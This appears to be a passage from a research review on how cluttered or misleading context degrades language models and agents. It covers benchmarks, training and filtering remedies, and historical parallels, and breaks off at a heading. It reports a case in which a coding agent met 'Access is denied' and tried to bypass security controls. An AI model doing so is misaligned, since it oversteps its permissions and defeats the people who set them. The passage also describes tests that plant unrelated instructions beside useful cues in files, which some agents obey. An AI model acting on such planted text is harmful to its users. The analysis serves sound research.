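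Another test would be to raise the model's attention to the needed passage without hiding the distractor. Under the attention account, the model should then answer correctly, whereas under the habit account it should still subtract the five kiwis. Dividing every score by 0.9 could not test this because it changed much more than the balance of attention between the two passages.

Researchers can also check whether wrong answers leave out needed facts or include extra ones. In short maths problems, most published errors include extra facts, and Qu and Gomes traced the failures in Llama-3.3-70B to the stage where it selects operations. This evidence favours the explanation that models learn a habit in training. Competition for attention is more plausible when a model has to find one passage among a thousand.

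### Whether the limit is permanent

Neither explanation implies that models will always be this easy to distract. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a needed passage with a fixed lead will eventually lose most of its share as competing text accumulates. But even a slowly growing lead can prevent this. The passage keeps half of the attention against N distractors of equal length if its lead is ln N, which is 6.9 points for a thousand distractors and 13.8 for a million. Ghaffari and colleagues say that changes to training or architecture could widen the lead, and that selecting the evidence first would reduce the number of competitors. A decoy identical to the truth except for the answer is a different problem, because no reader can reject it without outside information.

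If a model learned a habit from its training data, different data can change that habit. But a model trained to ignore more may also ignore remarks that matter. Similarly, when Hussain and Nielbo told models to be more independent, the models accepted fewer correct answers from others.

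## Agents in cluttered simulated workplaces

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the model read, and a wrong answer had no further effect. An agent gathers much of its own context by deciding which files to open and which tools to call. Its mistakes can also change what it reads later. If it overwrites a spreadsheet with figures from an old copy, it will read the wrong figures the next time it opens the file.

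Even a true and relevant message can lead to a harmful action if the agent misreads it. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported from its internal coding agents. An agent working on a legitimate task got the error "Access is denied", inferred that security controls might be blocking its progress, and tried to bypass them. It should have accepted the limit and looked for another way to do the task.

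Agents also take many steps, and they can go wrong at each one. To use invented numbers, if clutter caused a serious mistake at 1% of steps, an agent would complete 50 steps without one about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). But agents can also notice that something is wrong and reopen a file or repeat a search. If this agent caught and repaired three-quarters of its mistakes, it would succeed about 88% of the time. Tests that use single questions don't measure how well an agent recovers, so their results can't show how it will do.

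### Noise in user messages and tool results

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) added noise to existing tests of agents. In two of these tests, τ²-bench and VitaBench, the agent serves customers of businesses such as airlines, shops and delivery services. The researchers used a quarter of the tasks from each and ran each of these four times. They also used two sets of questions that require several searches.

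The paper gives the number of models as 24, but its results table lists 17. Eight of these appear both with and without reasoning, which makes 25 entries. On τ²-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with noise in the user's messages and 0.61 with noise in the tools' results, a relative drop of about 25% from the noise-free score. The average score across all 25 entries fell from 0.64 without noise to 0.56 with user noise and 0.42 with tool noise.

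Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often use its knowledge of language to work out what a confused customer means, but has no such knowledge to draw on when a tool gives it bad data. The τ²-bench results fit this conclusion, but on VitaBench the two kinds of noise did almost equal harm. Tool noise lowered the average score from 0.41 to 0.32, and user noise lowered it to 0.33. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either kind.

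They also report that reasoning ability is largely unrelated to robustness, and that reasoning models often build elaborate arguments around the noise instead of ignoring it. But their τ²-bench scores suggest that reasoning helped against tool noise. Of the eight models they tested with and without reasoning, six had a smaller relative drop with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.71 to 0.48 without reasoning (32%) and from 0.73 to 0.57 with it (22%). The two Gemini models did slightly worse with reasoning.

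For most of the models, noise did more harm in the middle of a task than near the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious early on and has few choices left at the end, whereas in the middle it has gathered enough information to act confidently and may accept a bad result as fact.

### What the noise contained

Much of this noise is not distraction in the sense used so far. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The correct record shows an economy ticket with one bag. The researchers changed the tool's result in five ways:

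- **Failure:** the tool returns an error because the reservation system is unavailable.
- **Incomplete result:** some fields, such as the cabin class, are missing.
- **False result:** the record shows a first-class ticket with three bags.
- **Misleading result:** the right number of bags comes with a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra baggage free.
- **Redundant result:** the right number comes with time stamps, log numbers and other useless fields.

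Only the redundant result is a plain distractor. The note about similar routes and the false record are misleading cues, and an agent can detect the false record only by checking another source. The unavailable system is closer to Clausewitz's friction, since it doesn't mislead the agent but still prevents it from doing its job.

Wang and colleagues report that tool failures did the most damage, while redundant or incomplete results did relatively little. If so, most of GPT-5.2's loss may be unrelated to distraction. However, the detailed scores behind this ranking look unreliable because one table lists identical scores in every column for three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much older than the other two.

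The researchers also designed the noise to be difficult. A language model G rewrote each message or tool result x according to a set of instructions θ. They revised these instructions repeatedly to make a strong reference agent do as badly as possible:

θ* = arg max L(reference agent, G(x; θ)), provided that the task can still be solved

Here L is the reference agent's loss of performance. The same instructions were then used for every agent. The resulting scores measure how well agents handle noise chosen to be disruptive, which may be worse than the noise an ordinary customer or database would produce.

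It is unclear how much the selection achieved. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest relative drop of all 25 entries on τ²-bench, at 19% with tool noise and 3% with user noise, even though the paper names it as an example of a reference agent. Noise that lowers a strong agent's score may lower weaker agents' scores even more, or the tuning may have made little difference. A comparison with untuned noise would help distinguish these explanations.

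### Cluttered folders and the effect of the harness

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) is a better test of clutter because it varies the number of unneeded files while keeping the other conditions the same. It has 200 office tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions, along with the files those users had in their folders. The tasks include writing reports, editing spreadsheets and making slides, and most need several kinds of work.

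To add clutter, the researchers created backups, old versions, duplicates, files with conflicting values and corrupted files, often with names similar to the originals. They left the files needed for the task unchanged. At the highest level of clutter, they made these decoys for every file in the folder, up to a limit of ten files. The agents also had to cope with missing software and brief network failures, but these were present at every level.

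All five harnesses used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The scores below are out of 100 and combine a checklist (30%) with another model's rating of the finished work (70%), so they are not success rates. The heavy-clutter scores come from subtracting the reported losses.

| Harness | Original folder | Heavy clutter | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.67 | 2% |
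| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.49 | 16% |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.45 | 13% |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.53 | 23% |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.08 | 25% |

Hermes, Claude Code and OpenCode scored within about two points of each other in the original folders, but with heavy clutter, OpenCode led the other two by more than six points. As with the added tools in NoisyBench, testing only on clean inputs would not have shown this gap.

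DuMate's result needs more caution because DuMate is a Baidu product, several of the researchers work at Baidu, and the 200 tasks come from DuMate's own users. The paper Niu and colleagues cite for the system also shares authors with the benchmark. DuMate's developers may have spent years, or at least many versions, improving it on requests like these, which were new to the other harnesses. An independent test on tasks from another platform would show how much of the advantage remains. Even without DuMate, the largest loss among the harnesses was about twice the smallest, although they all used the same model.

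The experiment doesn't identify which parts of a harness protect against clutter. DuMate may simply do more checking. With Opus 4.8 in the original folders, it averaged 1,039 seconds and 1.56 million tokens per task, against 464 seconds and 0.35 million for Claude Code. But time alone can't explain the pattern, because OpenClaw was the fastest of the five and lost fewer points than Claude Code or Hermes.

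Niu and colleagues also examined 50 failed runs each from DuMate and Claude Code, across all four models in the study. They attributed 36% of Claude Code's failures to losing track of the requirements or the relevant context, compared with 14% of DuMate's. In one failed run, DuMate had to write a report for investors using figures from Word documents. It gave the number of shares in a trading lot as 2,000 instead of 2,500, having inserted the number without tracing it to a source.

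How much the model affects the score depends on the harness, and vice versa. In the original folders, changing the model changed the score by at most 5 points in the DuMate harness, but by up to 21 in OpenClaw. Changing the harness changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by less than 5 points, but Opus 4.8's by up to 27. Most of that 27-point difference comes from Opus 4.8's low score with OpenClaw, since its scores with the other four harnesses are within 6 points of each other. The researchers added extra clutter only with Opus 4.8, so their results don't show whether another model would have lost more or fewer points in the same harness.

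### A helpful cue beside a distractor

In May 2026, Mavali and colleagues gave ten models the same harness and compared how well each one chose what to act on. The agents worked in a terminal, typing commands to inspect files, install programs and run code.

The researchers started from the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They removed a necessary detail from the user's instructions for each task until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve it, and left out six tasks that remained solvable. They then put the missing detail in a place the agent was likely to look, such as a code comment or a command's output, and put an unrelated instruction beside it.

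In one task, the user wants records recovered from a damaged database. The useful cue is that a log file is corrupted and there should be 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version in a separate file. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the cue, but only Opus ignored the distractor, noting that it was "not from the user". GPT-5.5 treated it as another requirement.

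An agent that ignored everything it found would resist every distractor but fail the tasks. Mavali and colleagues therefore measured two things. Cue use is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can solve with full instructions. Resistance is the share of distractors it sees but doesn't act on. These are the results for five of the ten models:

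| Model | Tasks solved with full instructions | Cue use | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% |

The two most capable models differed greatly in their resistance to distractors, and the much weaker Qwen model resisted almost twice as many as GPT-5.5. Skill at a task therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore unrelated instructions. Opus 4.7, however, used most of the cues and still ignored nearly all the distractors.

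The models were also more easily distracted by instructions that fit the task more closely. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of instructions unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files, and 50% of those written to suit the task. Qwen3.6-35B showed the same trend. The pattern resembles the difference between random and hard distractors in questions about documents, except that here the model follows the irrelevant text as an instruction instead of using it in an answer.

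When the researchers removed the helpful cue, the two models acted on the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points less often. An instruction seems to become more credible when it appears beside something useful. This can be reasonable, since a file that contains one requirement the user forgot to mention might contain another on the next line. A new employee might also follow a note about recording the kernel version, especially since doing so takes seconds and harms nothing.

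For this reason, a model with low resistance may still reason well and do its job. In many runs, the agent acted on both the cue and the distractor and still completed the user's task. The danger is that an agent will also follow an unrelated instruction to delete a file or send a message. Mavali and colleagues used harmless instructions, so their results can't show how often agents would refuse a harmful one.

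### Pop-ups and other screen noise

Some agents operate a computer by looking at images of its screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. *Caution for the Environment* by Ma and colleagues (2024), an early study of irrelevant material on screens, covered four kinds of distraction. It used fixed questions instead of a working computer, so an agent couldn't try to close a pop-up and carry on, as it can in more recent tests.

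OSWorld-Noisy, from *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), interrupts the agent once during each task. A notification may appear, a dialog box may cover the window, or another program may open as if a second person were using the computer. The interruption never adds text to the agent's window or changes the files that determine its score, and the agent can always recover in a few actions.

The researchers tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, on 300 tasks with and without an interruption. A task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The model solved 68 tasks (22.7%) without the interruption and 61 (20.3%) with it. A difference of seven tasks could be due to chance, but two versions of the model trained further on uninterrupted tasks also lost 2 to 3 percentage points, which makes a small real effect more likely.

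As in most of NoisyBench, allowing eight attempts hides part of the damage. Suppose an interruption lowers the chance of success on each attempt from 30% to 20%, a relative drop of a third. The chance of at least one success in eight falls from 94% to 83%, a relative drop of only about 12%. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to someone who asks an agent to book a flight, since they usually want it to work the first time.

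*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. It tests seven harnesses on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Six of the harnesses used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's own, used Claude Opus 4.8. The 42 kinds of noise include pop-ups, slow loading, incoming calls, controls that behave unexpectedly and confusing labels. With three attempts per task, the number of tasks completed fell by between 13.8% and 78.6%.

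Six of the seven harnesses used the same model, so this wide range is further evidence that the harness matters. However, part of the range may come from the tasks and noise, which differed between the two phone harnesses and the five web harnesses. The agents also had at most ten steps per attempt, and closing a pop-up uses one, so an agent that handles the pop-up perfectly can still fail by running out of steps.

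Wu and colleagues also compared the agents' actions with and without noise. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, a measure similar to those used for errors in speech recognition. The average was 0.81, where 0 means identical sequences, even when the agent completed the task both times. The noise may not account for all of this difference, because an agent can also choose different actions on two clean runs. Isolating the effect of the noise would require subtracting the difference between clean runs.

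### Comparing the scores

This table puts the clean and noisy scores side by side where the benchmarks give both for the same model.

| Benchmark | Clutter | Model | Clean score | Noisy score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNoiseBench (τ²-bench) | Failed, false or padded tool results | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 25% |
| AgentNoiseBench (τ²-bench) | Vague, contradictory or rambling messages | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 11% |
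| DuMateBench | Old, duplicate and conflicting files | Claude Opus 4.8 in Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 25% |
| DuMateBench | Old, duplicate and conflicting files | Claude Opus 4.8 in DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 2% |
| Mavali and colleagues' terminal tasks | Needed detail moved beside an unrelated instruction | GPT-5.5 | 73% | 62% | 15% |
| Mavali and colleagues' terminal tasks | Needed detail moved beside an unrelated instruction | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 56% | 20% |
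| OSWorld-Noisy | One interruption per task | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.7% | 20.3% | 11% |

The drops can't be used to rank the kinds of clutter, because the tasks, scoring and number of attempts differ. The terminal results also combine the effect of the distractors with the effect of having to find and use a missing detail. Opus 4.7 ignored nearly all the distractors but still solved fewer tasks, so most of its loss probably came from the missing detail. In 12% of its runs, it never saw the place where the detail was.

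### How simulated clutter differs from real clutter

Researchers decide how much clutter to add and what it looks like. DuMateBench makes decoys for at most ten files per task, while a shared company folder may hold thousands of old documents. But its decoys were written to resemble the right files, whereas many documents in a real folder would be easy to rule out.

The researchers also try to keep every task solvable, so that they can attribute failures to the agent. This means an agent should never give up in the test, although in real work it is sometimes right to stop or to admit that something is unknown. In one DuMateBench task, DuMate had to report on a Chinese power company, but its searches failed and it couldn't find a verified alternative. It marked the sections on news and market sentiment as "unverifiable". This counted as a failure, though an investor would probably prefer it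 to an invented answer.

Few of these tests include anything like an opponent. The tuned noise in AgentNoiseBench comes closest, but the instructions that produce it are fixed before the test begins. A human opponent could watch the agent and try a different deception when one stops working.

Time pressure is limited too. DuMateBench allows 30 minutes per task, the terminal tasks allow between 6 and 200 minutes, and the screen tests limit the number of steps. An agent that runs out of time or steps fails, but the task doesn't get harder while it thinks. In a conflict, by contrast, an agent's information might be out of date by the time it has finished checking it.

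Finally, these scores have no human baseline. A person given ten similar files with conflicting figures might also open the wrong one, especially when tired.

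## Tests of ways to reduce distraction

On GSM-IC, telling the model to ignore irrelevant information recovered part of the lost accuracy, and so did taking a majority vote over several of its answers. Researchers have also tried having the model reason for longer, training it further, and filtering the text before the model reads it.

### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that a detail is irrelevant, but also more chances to use it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses questions designed to show when the extra reasoning does harm. In one, the model reads that you have a cat and a dog, and that there is a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. It then has to say how many animals you have. The researchers wrote 2,500 such questions, with one to five distractors each, and the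 answer is always 2.

They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled test, they asked for more or less reasoning, using a token budget and keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink". In the natural test, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both tests as its reasoning got longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural test. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

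Answer length often correlates with errors only because hard questions take longer to answer. Suppose a model answers easy questions in 1,000 tokens and gets 90% right. It spends 4,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 50% right, but would have got only 30% right if it had stopped early. Its long answers are wrong five times as often as its short ones, even though the extra reasoning improved its accuracy on the hard questions.

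This can't explain R1's result, because every question contributed one answer to each rank. But an attempt can also be long because the model has already made a mistake. R1's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers asked for more reasoning, which suggests that its confusion caused the longer reasoning as much as it resulted from it. The evidence that longer reasoning does harm is stronger for Opus 4, whose accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more. But the instruction to "ultrathink" about two pets may itself have lowered accuracy by suggesting that the question had a catch.

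The harm also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC. Another set of questions imitated famous puzzles, such as the one about shared birthdays, but asked something trivial, such as how many rooms the text mentions. The models tended to recognize the puzzle and attempt its complicated solution. In the controlled test, adding distractors disguised the puzzle and raised accuracy, most clearly for o3.

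In a third task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which best predicted the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. Including the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students in the prompt largely corrected this. This method takes little effort but requires examples with known answers.

Using NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues make the broader claim that more reasoning often lowers accuracy when there are distractors. They found that the more similar a distractor was to its question, the more models wrote and the lower they scored. Longer distractors did not produce longer answers, so the amount of text doesn't explain the result. However, a similar distractor could separately lengthen the reasoning and lower accuracy. The experiment did not vary the length of reasoning while keeping the questions and distractors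 the same, so it can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

### Reasoning that copies the context

In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied one way that long reasoning goes wrong in newer models by measuring how much of the reasoning repeats the prompt word for word. They tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on arithmetic problems that need 10 to 20 operations and hide the relevant numbers in up to 64,000 tokens of other text.

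Every model copied more as the context grew. With 64,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55% to 64% of the problems right when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied, and wrote about 21,000 tokens. As it copied more, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and its reasoning grew to over 58,000 tokens. The pattern was the same among problems with equal numbers of steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain it. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the least. Its accuracy also fell when it copied more, but its reasoning did not get longer.

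Some of these failures happen because the model reaches its token limit before it can answer. In one example, a Qwen model had to find the three most common words in a long list of nonsense words. It copied the list into its reasoning until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, and never gave an answer.

Copying isn't always harmful, since a model may need to restate the facts it will use. For most of the models, correct answers were associated with copying mainly the relevant facts. A developer can't make a model copy this selectively by setting a longer or shorter budget, so Fang and colleagues changed the training.

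### Rewarding the model for finding the evidence

Developers can train a model further with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The simplest reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct guess or a correct answer from memory earns as much as one based on the right passage. Lee and colleagues therefore added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model quotes or paraphrases the helpful material in a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares this with the material known to be helpful, and the attempt earns an extra reward if the two match.

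They compared RARE with four alternatives on three open models. The scores below are harmonic means over NoisyBench's eleven tests, all with hard distractors.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| A prompt designed for long collections of documents | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
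| Reward for the final answer only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the final answer plus RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

RARE had the highest average for every model, but in the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers, and RARE added only about two points more. Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which the researchers attribute to the models losing abilities they already had.

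The paper's most striking result, an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents after training with RARE, is a mistake. That average would be a 55% improvement on 35.7, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is about 44.7, an improvement of 25%. Much of RARE's lead over the simpler reward here also comes from one reasoning test, where the model scored 33.4 with RARE and 15.9 without it. If that score had stayed at 15.9, the average would have been 39.4, against 38.1 for the simpler reward.

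The DeepSeek model's fourfold improvement with hard distractors is also smaller when measured as an ordinary average, which rose from 26.8 to 42.4. The original model averaged 48.5 without distractors.

The training must have improved more than the model's resistance to distractors, because on four of the eleven tests the trained model did better with hard distractors than the original had done without any. The results table omits the trained model's scores on clean inputs, so it doesn't show how much distractors still lower its scores. On documents, where finding the evidence should matter most, the trained model remained far behind the original's performance without distractors, scoring 45.0 on MultihopRAG against the original's 73.0. Adding RARE to the simpler reward lowered the trained model's scores on all three document tests by 2 to 4 points.

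RARE needs training data in which the helpful material is already known, and a second model to judge every attempt. Only users who can retrain the model can use RARE.

### Penalizing the use of distractors

Fang and colleagues also reward the use of evidence, but they add a penalty for copying distractors. They call the method GEAR. For a prompt x and a reasoning trace y, the reward is:

R = A + 0.1 × K − 0.3 × D

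- **A** is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **K** is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also appear in the relevant part of the prompt.
- **D** is the same share for the irrelevant part, leaving out sequences that appear in both.

An attempt with the right answer that copied only distractors still earns 0.7, while an attempt with the wrong answer earns at most 0.1, so the extra terms never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. They matter when attempts have the same result but use the context differently.

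The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems with contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They then tested the models on other benchmarks, including contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model, 128,000-token tests | Before training | Reward for right answers only | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 76.2 |

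GEAR added 2.1 to 4.6 points, and 1.5 to 2.8 points on tests of up to 32,000 tokens. As with RARE, most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers. On two of the tests, GEAR also shortened the 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 26% and 15% compared with the simpler reward. Both copying and errors fell when the researchers changed the training, which is better evidence than the correlation between the two.

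Neither half of the method works alone. When the researchers rewarded the use of evidence without penalizing distractors, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 on the longer tests, 8.3 points lower than with the simpler reward. Under the same conditions, the 35-billion-parameter model copied more from the prompt and reasoned for longer, presumably because copying everything also copies the evidence. The penalty alone lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the shorter tests from 78.5 to 72.0. General reluctance to use the context seems to make a model ignore useful information, just as general suspicion of other agents' answers does.

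The method depends on correct labels for what is relevant. For ordinary documents, a program picks one to three chunks, and a model writes a question that they can answer. Every other chunk counts as a distractor, even if it repeats or supports the same fact. A model trained this way could therefore lose reward for checking one passage against another, which it should do when passages may be false.

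### Practising on problems with distractors

A more direct remedy is to include irrelevant material in the training problems. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on the GSM-DC problems about campuses and supermarkets. These problems had up to 15 steps, and the researchers varied the number of distractors. The table gives the share of test problems, also with up to 15 steps, in which the model got every step right.

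| Distractors in training | Test with distractors | Test without distractors | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.91% | 81.95% | 46.04 |
| Few | 64.79% | 67.33% | 2.54 |
| Medium | 65.79% | 69.39% | 3.60 |
| Many | 77.95% | 82.30% | 4.35 |
| A mixture | 73.23% | 78.09% | 4.86 |

Training with many distractors removed about nine-tenths of the loss and did not lower the score on clean problems. The copy trained with few distractors has the smallest value in the difference column, but only because its score on clean problems was so low. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficult distractors are what matters, but this doesn't explain why training with a few distractors would make a model worse at problems that have none. Repeating the training would show whether that drop was due to chance.

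This trial comes close to testing whether models are distracted because they have a habit of using everything in the prompt or because irrelevant text competes for attention, since the copies of the model differed only in their training exercises. The result favours habit, because the copy trained with many distractors scored almost as well on tests with many distractors (76%) as on tests with few (78%). But the problems were short compared with a 128,000-token context, and the test distractors were of the same kind as those in training, so it is unclear whether such a model would also ignore other kinds of irrelevant material, such as an old spreadsheet.

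Training with distractors didn't help much with longer problems. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, the same copy scored 18.57% with distractors and 19.86% without them, so the extra steps caused its failures. The researchers then used a second model to score partial solutions and continued only the most promising ones. This raised the score with distractors to 24.17%, but it required generating and scoring several candidates at each step.

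Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, applied the idea to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and to retrieved documents. They had a language model change the names, places or dates in a passage that answers a question to produce a convincing distractor. They trained Llama on 2,589 examples that each paired a good passage with a distractor, and on about 7,750 more that taught it to plan its reasoning before answering.

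The score was the share of accurate answers minus the share with false statements. Its average over twelve sets of questions rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. Fine-tuning on the final answers alone lowered the average to 73.1%, much as this kind of fine-tuning had hurt the Qwen models on NoisyBench. RAFT, an earlier method that uses ordinary irrelevant passages as distractors, reached 80.9%.

Results varied widely around the average. The score rose by 24 points on technical support questions but fell by 12 on one set of financial questions and by 4 on HotpotQA. Eleven of the sets had only 100 questions each, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The gain on technical support came mostly from the model answering more of the questions. It had little to do with resisting false leads, since false answers rose from 3% to 4%.

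Kachuee and colleagues tried to separate the effects of distractor training and training in planning on the twelfth set, of 643 questions, but two of their reported scores don't match the rates beside them. By the rates, distractor training alone raised the score from 34.2% to 39.2%, as much as both kinds together, and training in planning alone raised it to 36.1%. By the reported scores, training in planning alone did slightly better (37.0%) than distractor training alone (36.1%). The experiment also can't show how much distraction remains, because it didn't include a test on the good passages alone.

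### Filtering before the model reads

A filter removes suspicious text before the model sees it, so the model needs no retraining. But the filter may also remove text the model needs, a risk that Gao and colleagues did not test in their filtering experiment. Lee and colleagues tried three methods that use a language model to refine or reorganize what goes into the context. These barely helped, partly because that language model could itself be distracted and sometimes discarded needed information.

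Won and colleagues instead use a classifier, the Sieve, with about 1/54 as many parameters as the main model, the Sage. The Sieve takes the question and all the retrieved passages as input, and rejects the whole set of passages if it estimates at least a 50% chance that one of them is misleading. Otherwise, the Sage answers the question or reports that the evidence is insufficient.

They tested the system on 491 sets of passages for medical questions. Of these, 116 supported an answer, 159 lacked the answer, and 216 contained both the answer and a misleading passage. The table compares the system with DTA-chatQA, a single language model trained to abstain. The figures for the 116 sets that supported an answer are calculated from the reported rates.

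| Result | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from good sets | 54 | 46 |
| Abstentions on good sets | 10 | 16 |
| Abstentions on the other 375 sets | 108 | 289 |
| Answers counted as wrong | 319 | 140 |

The filter-based system avoided 179 wrong answers and gave 8 fewer right ones, which looks like an excellent tradeoff in medicine. The system was also faster, taking 323 milliseconds per question instead of 502, because the main model doesn't read the sets that the filter rejects.

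Filtering does more harm than these numbers reflect. The numbers are consistent with each other only if every answer from a set with a misleading passage counts as wrong, even when it names the right treatment. All 216 of those sets contained the needed evidence, so a filter that rejects them also discards that evidence, yet the scoring counts each rejection as a success. The comparison is also between two complete systems, so some of the difference may come from the main model.

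Whether the filter helps overall also depends on how often searches return bad sets. More than three-quarters of the test sets were bad. If only 50 of 1,000 searches returned a bad set, and both systems behaved as they did in the test, the filter-based system would give about 66 fewer right answers and abstain on only about 24 more of the bad sets. These figures are rough because the test showed a loss of only 8 right answers in 116, but a filter that helps on a heavily contaminated collection could do more harm than good on a clean one.

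Removing only the misleading passage would avoid much of the loss from rejecting a whole set. Won and colleagues tried this on sets of five passages by leaving out each passage in turn and running the classifier again on the other four. The main model then reached 86.7% accuracy on 113 rejected sets from one collection of general questions and 94.3% on 71 from another. The researchers had created the misleading passages themselves. The method works best when a set has only one such passage, because if two repeat the same falsehood, leaving out either one still leaves the other.

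### Gains and remaining gaps

The trials used different models, tests and scores, so the remedies can't be ranked by the size of their gains. Only a few trials include a comparison showing how much distraction remains.

| Remedy | Trial | Result | Remaining gap to clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Claude Opus 4, counting questions with distractors | Nearly 100% → about 85–90% | No gain; the gap grew with length |
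| Majority vote of 20 answers | code-davinci-002, GSM-IC | 72.4% → 88.1% | 7.9 points |
| Reward for right answers plus RARE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, NoisyBench with hard distractors | 6.3 → 25.6 | 6.8 points below the untrained model's clean score |
| GEAR | Qwen3.5-9B, tests of up to 128,000 tokens | 70.2 → 74.8, compared with rewarding right answers only | Not measured |
| Training with many distractors | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM-DC | 35.9% → 78.0%, compared with training on clean problems | About 4 points |
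| PrismRAG | Llama 3.1 70B, twelve sets of questions | 78.4% → 83.8% | Not measured |
| Sieve and Sage | Medical questions, compared with DTA-chatQA | Wrong answers 319 → 140; right answers 54 → 46 | Not measured |

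## Soldiers and commanders under information overload

Commanders have long had to act on cluttered and unreliable information. A language model that makes mistakes when given cluttered information may still make fewer than a person would, so human performance matters as much as the models' scores.

### Clausewitz and Wohlstetter on noise

In *On War* (Book I, chapter 6), Clausewitz writes that much of what an army hears about its enemy is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. He dismisses the textbook advice to trust only information that is certain, which would leave a commander with almost nothing to act on. Instead, he says, an officer has to judge what is probable.

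Clausewitz worried more about reports that agree than reports that conflict, because a contradiction at least makes an officer look harder at both sides. When each report confirms and embellishes the last, an inexperienced officer may act in haste on a false picture. He counts one error several times, as if each report were independent evidence. Suppose that reports are right 70% of the time and that an attack at first seems as likely as not. Three independent reports of an attack raise its probability to 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If the second and third messengers are only repeating the first, the probability is still 70%.

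Clausewitz adds that frightened people believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it as they pass it on. He advises the commander to hold to his own convictions like a rock in the sea. But a commander who does this may dismiss true alarms as well as false ones. Hussain and Nielbo measured a similar problem in language models, where instructions that helped a model resist wrong answers also made it reject right ones.

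Clausewitz was writing mainly about misleading cues, while the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave irrelevant material a larger role in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called the evidence that pointed to the Japanese attack "signals" and the irrelevant or contradictory material around it "noise". American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and officials knew that war was close. But the same messages and reports also suggested attacks in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union. The army in Hawaii expected sabotage, so it parked its planes close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them more vulnerable to bombing.

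Wohlstetter stresses that the signals are easy to pick out only after the attack. In most of the model experiments, researchers decide in advance which sentences are irrelevant, but nobody in 1941 had sorted the reports that way. A list of missed signals also leaves out the similar reports that officials were right to dismiss, so it can't show how distractible they were.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

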